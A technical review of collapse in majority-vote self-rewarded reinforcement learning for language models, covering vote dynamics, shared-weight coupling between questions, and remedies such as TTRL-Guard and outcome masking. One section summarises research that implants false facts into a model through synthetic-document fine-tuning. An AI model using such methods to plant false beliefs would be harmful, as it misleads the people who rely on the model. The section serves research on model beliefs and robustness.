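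The kernel also stays nearly constant while training determines which answer wins and grows later, so models reached 95 percent sooner than predicted. Llama-1B needed about half the predicted number of steps, and Qwen-7B needed about 91 percent of the predicted number.

These runs all used single-token answers, with no clipping, KL penalty or entropy bonus. Hwang and colleagues do not settle what happens with long chains of reasoning, which add many ways of reaching each answer.

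In lower-precision training, rounding as well as the votes could affect which of two close answers wins. The training runs used 32-bit numbers, and at η = 0.1 a typical step differed from the kernel's prediction by about half a percent. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, rounding made the logits jump, so the error was 6.6 times as large as the predicted step.

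## How a correct minority answer disappears

A correct answer's probability never reaches zero, but if the model never samples that answer, it gets no reward, however accurate the reward function is. Under a majority-vote reward, a correct answer can go unrewarded even while the model still samples it, because it must also win the vote.

### Losing the vote and leaving the sample

An answer with probability p appears at least once in a group of G samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, the same formula as pass@k. At p = 0.0001 and G = 64, that is 0.6 percent, or about one group in 157. The table compares this chance with the answer's chance of winning the vote when a single wrong answer has all the remaining probability. A tie counts as half a win.

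| Probability of the correct answer | Appears in a group of 64 | Wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | practically always | 5% |
| 30% | practically always | 0.04% |
| 10% | 99.9% | practically never |
| 1% | 47% | practically never |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | practically never |

When the model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, that answer makes up about 19 of the 64 samples but wins the vote only about once in 2,300 rounds. It is therefore almost never rewarded, even while the model still produces it often.

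Majority-vote training penalises a correct answer that appears among the sampled responses but loses the vote. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the 18 and 0 for the rest. Under GRPO, each of the 18 then has an advantage of +0.88 and each correct response has −1.13. If an answer key had determined the reward, each correct response would have had an advantage of +1.48.

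The correct answer declines more slowly as it becomes rare. If the model gives only two answers, a group without the correct one is unanimous and leaves the model unchanged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent. At a probability of 0.0001, more than 99 percent of groups are silent, so the correct answer hardly declines. Recovery would be just as slow. If a perfect answer key replaced the vote at that point, GRPO with groups of 64, η = 0.1 and a separate logit for each answer would need about 6,000 steps on that question to bring the correct answer back to 1 percent.

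With three or more answers, a group can miss one of them and still produce an update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens to a rare correct answer under an answer key. If all correct answers together have probability μ and the rare one has τ, the chance is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G.

The first term is the chance that a group misses the rare answer. The other two subtract the cases where the group's answers are all correct or all wrong, which produce no update. For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability of an update that misses the rare answer is 45 percent with groups of 2, 72 percent with groups of 5, 66 percent with groups of 8 and 19 percent with groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update and large ones usually contain the rare answer, so this probability is highest for groups of intermediate size.

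### Wrong majorities and unlucky votes

A majority label can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because an unlucky vote picked a different answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote of m samples picks the less probable answer. The label is then wrong with probability

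U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

If the more probable answer is right, U equals V. If it is wrong, U equals 1 − V, because only an unlucky vote can produce the right label. Wang and colleagues also show that V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²), where ρ is the probability of the correct answer. More samples therefore shrink V but do not affect B.

When the correct answer has a probability of 60 percent, increasing the vote from 9 samples to 65 cuts the share of wrong labels from 27 to 5 percent. On questions where the correct answer is in the minority, the larger vote makes the labels worse, as in the earlier two-answer example. With more than two answers, an unlucky vote can also pick another wrong answer, so U is at least 1 − V on these questions.

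Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, with votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples. Larger votes gave steadier labels and accuracy, as expected from the smaller V. A general-purpose Qwen model of the same size showed the other kind of error on AIME 2025. Its majority labels were nearly all wrong throughout training, yet agreement among its samples rose toward 100 percent while its accuracy fell to zero.

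Vote counts cannot show in advance whether the majority is right, since a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting a wrong majority generally requires outside supervision. *CoRE* (2026) describes a partial workaround that uses the model's confidence and the links between responses to find small, coherent groups of correct ones. Removing either signal reduced the method's performance to nearly that of majority voting. The method can help only where correct responses are more confident and coherent than wrong ones.

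### Tracking individual problems

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B using majority votes over 64 responses, with 30 passes through AMC and MATH-500 and 60 through AIME 2024 and 2025. They sorted the problems into six classes by comparing each problem's share of correct responses at the first three checkpoints with its share at the last five.

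| Class | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 0.7 | at least 0.6 |
| Degraded | at least 0.5 | more than 0.2 lower |
| Learned | below 0.15 | at least 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | more than 0.15 lower |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | at most 0.15 lower, or higher |
| Always wrong | below 0.15 | below 0.5 |

Across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5 percent of problems were stable, 21.6 percent were degraded and 0.7 percent were learned, or 31 degraded problems for every learned one.

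On MATH-500, 53.8 percent of problems degraded for Llama, 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, and none of the three models learned more than 0.6 percent. Since MATH-500 has 500 problems and AIME 2025 has 30, Llama on MATH-500 accounts for about 269 of the roughly 343 degraded cases, so the 31 to 1 ratio of degraded to learned problems mostly reflects one model on one benchmark. The definitions also widen the ratio, because a problem that improves from 0.3 to 0.9 counts as marginal stable, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.35 counts as degraded.

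Lin and colleagues found the most damage where a model was moderately capable. Qwen3-4B already solved most of MATH-500 reliably, and Llama had little to lose on AIME 2025 because it solved almost none of the problems.

Lin and colleagues also measured how often the correct answer won the vote on problems that ended up degraded or always wrong. For Llama on MATH-500, this share fell from about 58 percent to nearly zero by the last third of training. They call the early period, in which the correct answer can still win, the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the AIME problems.

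Most of these early wins probably came from questions where the correct answer was the most common one, despite the name "correct minority". About 60 percent of the group that Lin and colleagues measured were degraded problems, which start with at least half their responses correct. That share is close to the 58 percent of votes won. The correct answer on these problems became a minority during training. Chance in the voting can hardly explain this on half of a benchmark, because a vote among 64 responses rarely overturns a clear majority. Training on other questions, which changes the same weights, is a more likely cause.

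### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many problems falls. Suppose training raises accuracy on 60 of 100 problems from 0.75 to 1 and lowers it on 20 others from 0.6 to 0. The first group adds 15 points to the average and the second takes away 12, so the benchmark score rises by 3 points although the model no longer solves 20 of the problems. Lin and colleagues explain their results this way.

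The paper's figures do not fit its explanation. Llama's accuracy on the degraded problems fell by an average of 0.63, which alone should have cut its MATH-500 score by 34 points, but the reported score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy changes by class imply a fall of about 9 points, but the score rose by almost 4. The stable problems cannot have made up the difference, because accuracy on them fell slightly in both models. The mismatch could arise if the scores came from the best checkpoint and the classes were based on the last ones.

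Other experiments give stronger evidence that the damage occurs than that it is this large. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on MATH-500 with ordinary majority voting, and it scored 57.4 percent at the final checkpoint, which would be impossible if over half the problems had collapsed. With their own method, which protects against forgetting, the model still solved about 90 percent of the problems that its initial majority had solved.

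Shen and colleagues found a clearer loss in Qwen3-1.7B on the 40 problems of AMC23. Majority-vote training reduced coverage, the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 samples, from 90 to 77.5 percent, even though average accuracy rose from 46 to 56 percent. After training with an answer key instead, coverage was 92.5 percent. But under the same majority-vote reward, the coverage of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 89 to 93 percent on 370 MATH-500 problems.

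### The flip rate as a warning

For a single problem, the flip rate is the share of recent steps at which the majority answer changed:

FR = (number of changes in the last W steps) / W.

Lin and colleagues use W = 5. They also compute a batch-level rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changed from the previous step. Both versions can be computed without knowing which answer is correct.

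The flip rate, or how often successive labels differ, falls early because votes are very sensitive to a lead. With two answers and 64 samples per vote, the flip rate is 50 percent at an even split, 10 percent when the minority answer has 40 percent of the probability, and 0.1 percent when it has 30 percent. The flip rate can therefore drop almost to zero while the losing answer still makes up nearly a third of the samples, which leaves some time to intervene.

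In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate peaked and then fell before average accuracy dropped. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1 percent of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3 percent after the flip rate had collapsed. A falling flip rate means one answer is taking over, but that answer may well be the right one. A problem that starts with a confident wrong majority never flips, so the flip rate gives no warning.

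### Whether the loss is permanent

Lin and colleagues describe the damage as irreversible, but they show only that degraded problems rarely recovered during the rest of the run. In runs of this length, a permanent loss and a very slow recovery would look the same, because an answer with a probability of 0.0001 has only a 17 percent chance of appearing even once in 30 votes of 64 answers each. Hwang and colleagues found stronger evidence of lock-in on multiple-choice questions, where they saw no reversal after fixation, though only over 300 steps of the same training.

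A different reward can reverse the loss as long as the model still samples the correct answer. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to judge answers, using a separate set of labelled problems. When this judge rejects the majority answer, it checks the second most common one, which becomes the label if it passes. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The correct answer is 1, but the majority answer was 3. The judge chose 1 at updates 10, 13 and 34, and 1 later became the majority answer. At the end of training, 24 of 32 samples were correct, whereas the model trained by ordinary voting answered 3 every time.

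On another problem, the judge rejected the wrong majority answer at all eight visits, but ties in the vote prevented it from choosing a replacement, and the model never recovered. Taking the reward away from a wrong answer does not by itself bring back the right one. Shen and colleagues picked both problems as clear illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often either outcome occurs. The successful rescue also began early, so it does not show that a judge could undo fixation at 95 percent.

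### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate and the share of responses that agree with the majority. It has three parts.

The scaled-rewards method gives each problem a weight of 1 − 0.5 × FR, where FR is the flip rate, so unstable labels count for less. The weight falls by a further 30 percent if the flip rate is above 0.3 while more than 60 percent of responses agree. It falls by 15 percent if responses have agreed strongly and their answer has never been contested, in case they have settled on a wrong answer. The weight has to multiply the training loss, as it does in the combined method, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which would cancel a weight applied equally to all of them.

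While the flip rate is above 0.3, any minority answer with at least eight of the 32 responses used for the update also earns a small reward. This part of the loss has a weight of at most 0.3. The reward helps wrong minority answers as much as right ones, and it applies only in close contests, unlike the general bonuses for rare answers in a later section. An answer that the model gives 30 percent of the time against a single rival would usually have enough responses to qualify, but the vote would flip too rarely for the reward to apply.

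If a problem was once contested and its recent agreement averages more than 50 percent, training skips it with probability 0.7. It skips at most a quarter of the problems in one step. Skipping a problem stops further reinforcement of a wrong answer, but also of a right answer that narrowly became the most common.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four benchmarks. CoVerRL trains the model to verify answers as well as produce them, and SCOPE weights responses by the model's confidence in their steps.

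| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| CoVerRL | 27.6 | 43.3 | 58.0 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| Scaled rewards only | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Minority rewards only | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| Skipped updates only | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat ordinary majority voting by 2 to 5 points. It beat both rivals on the Qwen models, though by only 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B. On Llama, it came slightly behind SCOPE. Its largest gain over majority voting was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.1 percent with TTRL-Guard and 15.6 percent with majority voting, a difference of two or three problems out of 30.

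On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the combined share of degraded and marginally degraded problems from 60.2 to 28.0 percent for Llama and from 15.8 to 5.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of learned problems stayed at or below 1 percent for both models, so the method mostly preserves correct answers the models already had. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when initial accuracy is between about 30 and 70 percent, and warn that settings tuned on one dataset may lower accuracy on another.

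## How one answer spreads across questions

The mean flow F pushes each question toward its own leading answer. It cannot explain why a collapsed model gives the same answer to almost every question, or why the number of training questions affects whether the model collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, running each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In three repeats with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

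Too much training on individual problems cannot be the cause. In 600 steps, the model trained on each problem 600 times when the set had 32 problems, fewer than 40 times when it had 512, and about once when it had 16,384.

He et al. suggest that a small set of problems lets the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation but hardly tests it, because a collapsed model has necessarily moved further from its starting point.

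Wrong labels alone are not enough to cause the collapse either. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because a wrong answer won the vote among 64 samples with more than 40 percent. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, but accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved.

### Linkage between questions

Earlier sections mostly treated each question as a separate population. In a real model, the same weights produce the answers to all questions, so an update on one question also changes the others. The kernel, which measured such side effects among the answers to one question, can measure them between questions too:

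K(i, j) = ∇z(i) · ∇z(j),

where z(i) is a logit for question i and the gradients are with respect to the weights. The larger K(i, j) is, the more a push on question j's logit moves question i's.

An answer to one question can become more probable because of rewards earned on another. Genetics has a similar effect, called hitchhiking. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, which is called linkage. When a favoured variant spreads, it therefore carries along the variants that happen to lie next to it, even if these are neutral or slightly harmful.

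The mechanisms differ, however. Hitchhiking requires both variants to be in the same individual, and recombination gradually separates them by shuffling chromosomes between generations. A model answers different questions in separate rollouts, so two answers are never passed on together, and there is no recombination to separate questions that depend on the same weights. A closer match is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits.

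Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of sharing by training on 448 sets of 2 to 64 multiple-choice questions. In the sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68 percent of questions, compared with 83 percent without sharing. A simulation based on the starting kernel had predicted 67 percent, and it also predicted which letters would become more or less common across the questions, with a correlation of 0.97. The letter B labels unrelated answers in different questions, so a general rise in B has nothing to do with the answers' content.

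Including the effects between questions cut the Brier score from about 0.17 to 0.08 in one group of 1,392 questions. The closed formula that replaces the simulation was less reliable for large sets, where its predictions were too confident. The formula includes only the average push between questions, but questions that settle early keep pushing the others toward the answers that won on them, and those answers depend partly on chance.

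Collapse can also spread when the labels are correct. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that updates from finite batches favour the responses that happened to be sampled, and that this loss of alternatives spreads between questions related in meaning. Their analysis covers one update and two questions, as Ding points out, so it doesn't explain a threshold in the number of questions.

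### A push that all questions share

Ding explains the threshold with a model of N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit of + on question i is

z(i) = u(i) + λv.

Here u(i) applies only to question i, and all questions share v. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each logit. In a language model, v could be a general preference for a certain number or answer format.

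Each question supplies 1/N of the training signal. Its own parameter u(i) receives only that share, while v receives the signal from every question. On average, the logits change at the rate

dz(i)/dt = (η/N) × F(z(i)) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions).

The coupling appears squared because it scales both the gradient that v receives and the effect of v on the logits.

Suppose half the questions lean toward + with a logit of 0.5, a probability of 62 percent, and half lean equally toward −. Their F values average to zero, so v does not change. Now suppose chance shifts every logit by 0.1 toward +. F rises to 0.067 on the questions leaning toward +, which now have a logit of 0.6, and weakens to −0.047 on the others, which now have a logit of −0.4. The average F is now about +0.010, which pushes v further toward +.

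The opposite happens on questions where the model is confident. If the logits start at 2 and −2, which is 88 percent confidence, the same shift changes the two values of F to 0.076 and −0.084. Their average is negative, so it pushes v back.

The difference comes from the shape of F, which rises until the probability reaches 79 percent (a logit of 1.317) and then falls. A push shared by all the questions therefore grows when their probabilities are below this point and shrinks when they are above it. If confidence varies among the questions, the push grows whenever F's average slope across them is positive.

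### The critical number of questions

A common push can grow only until the questions settle on their own answers. If they all start with the same confidence, and a is the size of their logits, then a increases at the rate (η/N) × F(a), while the logarithm of the common shift increases at the rate ηλ² × F′(a), where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating up to the peak of F gives the total growth of the logarithm:

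Λ = λ²N × ln(F* / F(a₀)).

F* is the peak value, 0.096, and a₀ is the starting value of a. With more questions, each one settles more slowly, but the common shift grows at the same rate per step, so it has more time to grow. For λ = 0.1 and a₀ = 0.5, the logarithm in the formula is 0.514. The shift then grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 questions and about 29,000 with 2,000.

Collapse occurs when the shift becomes large enough to overturn the answers on the other side. How much growth this takes depends on the size of the initial shift, which comes from sampling noise. In Ding's simulations, the threshold was at about Λ = 2.6, or growth by a factor of 13. The critical number of questions is therefore

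N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F* / F(a₀))) = 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506.

Simulations with these settings gave 536. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ding fitted the 2.6 to simulations that included this case. Better support is that Λ at the threshold stayed between 2.1 and 3.6 across twelve combinations of coupling and starting confidence, while N_c ranged from 60 to 8,740. The value 506 is close to the range in which He and colleagues' runs began to collapse, but this is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ and did not measure it in a language model.

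Above the critical number, simulated accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent while the reward rose to nearly 1. Other settings changed the critical number by very different amounts:

- A batch 16 times as large raised it only from 355 to 765.
- Raising the group size under GRPO from 3 to 16 increased it from about 550 to 1,560.
- The Adam optimiser raised it about ninefold.
- If 30 percent of questions started undecided and the rest confident, it was about 14,700.

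When the model started with more than 79 percent confidence on every question, it did not change its answer to any of them, even in runs ten times as long. Ding therefore suggests training first on questions where the model is already confident, but did not test this. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse within three passes, which is consistent with the idea.

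Shared weights can also protect against collapse. Training that makes the model more confident in its answer to one question may also make it more confident in its different answers to other questions. Those answers then settle sooner, which leaves less time for a shared push towards one answer to grow. In the simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting logit of 0.5, a protective coupling half as strong as λ prevented collapse at every size tested, up to 32,768 questions.

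### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer that receives six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly on correct labels, then on the majority vote of three of its own sampled answers to each question. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training questions ended with the same answer. For one starting network, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training questions, and all six did with 512 or more. Starting with less confident answers made collapse more common.

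To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network twice on each question, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted the second output from the first. This cancels any shift that affects all inputs equally. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. The design partly guarantees this result, because the subtraction forces opposite answers to a question and its swapped version, so the network can hardly give one answer to everything.

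Restoring the shared direction is a better test, and Ding did this by adding an adjustable bias that moved every answer the same way. With a weak bias, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, and with stronger biases, 335 of 336 did.

Predictions made from the starting network, using its initial logits and a kernel summarised by a few averages, were much less successful. Ding compared the predicted and observed chances of collapse for 154 combinations of settings and number of questions. The two fell on the same side of 50 percent in 71 percent of cases, slightly fewer than the 73 percent achieved by always predicting collapse. The average predicted chance was 46 percent, but 71 percent of runs collapsed. The predictions were better at ranking risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, they assigned the higher risk to the first about 87 percent of the time. Much of this accuracy came from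 distinguishing the networks without a shared direction from the rest.

In one case, the starting answers were so confident that the theory predicted a common push would barely grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The theory fails partly because the kernel changes during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in one pass through the data, while the shared coupling only halved. But some other networks also collapsed unexpectedly, even though their kernels changed little.

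Hwang and colleagues had more success with a fixed kernel, perhaps because their LoRA training barely changed the kernel before the winning answers emerged. They also kept the measured effects between individual questions instead of averaging them.

### Balancing the answers in a batch

If collapse means giving the same answer to every question, an obvious remedy is to reward variety across the batch. Ding added a bonus of β × H(p̄) to the training objective, where p̄ is the average probability of + in the batch and H is the entropy. The bonus is largest when p̄ is one half, so it has no effect on a balanced batch but counteracts a shift of all the questions toward the same answer. The model can still become confident in its answer to each question. According to the theory, any β above 0.5 stops a shared shift from growing.

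The Transformer runs were consistent with this threshold. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed. With β = 0.25, two of eight did, and with β between 0.5 and 2, none of 24 did. But accuracy still fell from 82 percent to about chance. The network confidently gave each answer to roughly half the questions, but chose between the answers by an arbitrary rule. No simple feature of the input matched that rule more than 58 percent of the time.

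A possible reason is that the kernel has other directions besides the one that moves all answers together. These make + more likely on some questions and less likely on others, so the batch stays balanced. The strongest of them was about a third as strong as the common direction and more than 50 times as strong as a typical question's effect on itself. When the bonus blocks the common direction, one of these can grow instead. A measure of answer variety across questions would miss this second kind of collapse.

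The bonus also relies on the correct answers being about evenly split. If 90 percent of them were +, the bonus would push a perfectly accurate model toward mistakes.

### Masking the answer

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with a majority-vote reward and an equally large reward for correct formatting. By the last 50 steps, the model answered 1 to nearly every problem, although 1 was correct for only about 2.4 percent of them. Accuracy on the sampled responses fell from 44 to 2.4 percent while the reward rose almost to its maximum. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a sum was −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

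Their collapse theorem starts from the logit of answer k to question x:

z(k, x) = w(k) · h(x) + b(k).

The vector h(x) represents the question and the reasoning so far, w(k) holds the weights for answer k, and the bias b(k) is the same for all questions. When k wins a vote, b(k) rises, which makes k more probable, and so more likely to win, on every other question. Once every sample is k, GRPO's advantages are zero and the model stops changing. A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it grows with the number of changed tokens and the final answer has only a few. Ye and colleagues conclude that one shared answer is an attracting equilibrium.

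The proof does not show that training must end there. When k loses a vote on another question, b(k) falls, so the outcome depends on the combined effect of all the questions. A model that gives a different unanimous answer to each question also has zero advantages everywhere, so by this argument it is just as stable. Ding's condition on the average slope of F helps to explain when a common push can outgrow the differences between questions.

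Ye and colleagues' remedy, Outcome-Masked GRPO, calculates rewards from the final answers but blocks the gradient on the answer tokens, so training can reinforce only the reasoning and the format. The method also rewards each answer by its share of the samples instead of by a winner-takes-all vote. To get more samples with little compute, it prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions to generate a short final answer.

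Without the mask that blocked the gradient, the collapse returned even with the other changes in place. Training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal gradient from the agreement reward, gradually got worse with half, and soon collapsed with three quarters.

The table gives average scores in percent on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. Where training later collapsed, the majority-vote scores come from the best checkpoint, so they understate the damage.

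| Model | Majority vote | Outcome-Masked GRPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

A larger model delayed the problem but did not remove it. With majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3 to 79.8 percent on a set of 5,000 MATH problems, then fell to 75.1. With the mask, it peaked at 80.6 and finished at 80.3. On the smallest model, a training step took about 59 seconds with the mask, compared with 38 for majority voting, mainly because of the extra comparisons.

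Ye and colleagues present a second theorem that masking prevents collapse, but the proof shows only that the direct gradient on the answer disappears. Updates to the reasoning still change weights that help produce the answer. The reward also favours the majority as before, so training can still reinforce reasoning that leads to a wrong but popular answer. If a response were a single answer token, as in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, masking it would leave nothing to train on.

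### Errors that cancel and corrections that spread

Shared weights can also make wrong labels less harmful, because errors on different questions largely cancel within a batch, as Wilson and colleagues found. If the errors on B questions point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only in proportion to √B. Updates from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to B. Wilson and colleagues found that this shared direction began to dominate at around 50 questions. With batches of 256, the combined error was 43 percent as large as the correct-label update at the start of training and 24 percent as large after 20 steps.

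Reward errors that push the update in the same direction do not cancel out, however large the batch. When 20 percent of the correct rewards were flipped based on response length, the cosine similarity between the resulting update and the correct-label update fell to 0.29. Flipping 30 percent made the update point slightly away from the correct one.

A push toward the same answer on every question is this second kind of error, and Wilson and colleagues may have seen slight evidence of something similar. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for correct labels, so errors accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict. In Ding's theory, a small common push can grow into a collapse, but Wilson and colleagues analysed only 20 steps, too few to show whether this one would.

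They recommend fresh and varied questions because errors may build up when the same ones return. That advice is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' results, in which training was safe with 32 questions repeated 600 times but not with thousands of questions seen a few times each. The advice and the results may concern different harms. Repetition can entrench a wrong answer to a particular question, while a large set gives a push common to many questions more time to spread.

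Some corrections spread to other problems even when the model trains on a single problem, so errors cannot cancel across a batch. He et al. chose six MATH-500 problems on which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one. The reward was trajectory-level entropy rather than a majority vote. Although training reinforced wrong answers to these six problems, the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The protective coupling would produce this result if the model already favoured the right answers to those two problems overall, even though greedy decoding missed them. They were also the two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually likely to benefit from any training that made the model more confident.

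## Lock-in of mistaken beliefs and of values

A model can fix on a wrong answer without holding a mistaken belief. The collapsed model that had fixed on 0 still correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sucrose in its reasoning before answering 0. A fixed answer looks more like a belief if the model gives it however the question is worded, states high confidence in it, and relies on it when answering other questions. For example, a model that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia would also say that the country's parliament is there.

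### Tests of belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of this kind for false facts they had implanted, such as the claim that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B through persuasive prompts, edits to particular weights, or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted. Some tests measured whether the model used the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. In others, the researchers told the model to distrust what it had been taught, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They also compared the model's internal representation of the false claim with its representations of true ones.

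Models given false facts in a prompt used them in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Editing the facts into a model's weights hardly affected how it handled related tasks. Models fine-tuned on documents containing the facts passed most of the tests, except when a fact contradicted basic knowledge. A single test can give a misleading result. One fine-tuned model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly called the law false when asked to find the errors in a text.

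Nobody appears to have run these tests on a model after self-rewarded training. There is some reason to expect such training to produce weaker beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents helped greatly in making an implanted fact carry over to other tasks, whereas majority-vote training rewards one answer to one wording of a question.

*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on rephrasing. Its method relies on a correct answer staying common when the model rewrites the question, while a popular wrong answer may depend on the wording. For each question, the method trains on the answer whose frequencies under the two wordings have the highest harmonic mean. An answer with 60 percent under one wording and 10 percent under the other has a harmonic mean of 17 percent, so the method would prefer an answer with 35 percent under both. The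 method came first in 28 of 30 comparisons, which suggests that some wrong majorities do depend on wording. No one seems to have tested whether they still do after ordinary voting has locked them in. Rephrasing alone would also be a weak test, since a model that answers 1 to every question would pass it.

Ding and Hwang and colleagues found that fixed answers affect answers to other questions through shared weights. But their experiments showed only a letter or a general preference for one output spreading. A belief would instead change the answers that logically depend on it.

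### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. A score of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every band.

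Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, trained models to state a confidence c with each answer, without using correct labels. The reward for c was −(c − target)². In one version, the target was 1 if the answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. In their own method, the target was the share of samples that gave that answer, taken from a slowly updated record of earlier rounds. The table gives the calibration error of Qwen3-4B.

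| Benchmark | Before training | Majority label as target | Recorded answer share as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.383 | 0.158 | 0.091 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.739 | 0.595 | 0.065 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.155 |

On AIME, the model trained with majority labels answered 27 percent of questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, a calibration error of 0.595 means its average stated confidence was about 86 percent. The model was even more overconfident before training, so self-reward did not create the problem. But on Natural Questions, where the model was right only 11 percent of the time, training with majority labels barely reduced its overconfidence.

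They also made the smaller model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On AIME, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 65 to 57 percent, where 50 percent is guessing. It also fell on the other three benchmarks in this comparison. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell on the two factual benchmarks but rose on the two mathematical ones.

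The reward formula explains how a model can become fixed on a wrong answer and state high confidence in it. Once every sample agrees, the majority target is 1, so stating 100 percent confidence earns the highest reward whether or not the answer is right. Using the answer's current share as the target would not help, because that share is also 1. The record does help, because each pass through the data moves it only 1 percent of the way to the new shares. If an answer starts at 30 percent and every sample then gives that answer, its recorded share is only 37 percent after ten passes.

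Training with correct labels can also make a model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes severe overconfidence after ordinary training of this kind and attributes it to rewarding each whole response as either right or wrong. High stated confidence after majority-vote training therefore has more than one possible cause.

### Why trained agreement stops being evidence

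Agreement among a model's samples can be evidence that an answer is correct, but majority-vote training can remove that evidence. Suppose that before training, the most common answer is right on 50 of 100 questions, and at least 90 percent of samples give that answer on 30 of those 50 questions but on only 3 of the others. An answer with this much agreement is right with probability 30/33, or 91 percent. If training makes the model always give the answer that was initially most common, all 100 questions have full agreement, but an answer with full agreement is right with probability only 50 percent.

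In Bayes' rule, agreement counts as evidence through the ratio

P(agreement | answer right) / P(agreement | answer wrong).

This ratio fell from 10 before training to 1 afterwards. Vote shares no longer separate safe answers from doubtful ones, and drawing more samples cannot restore the difference.

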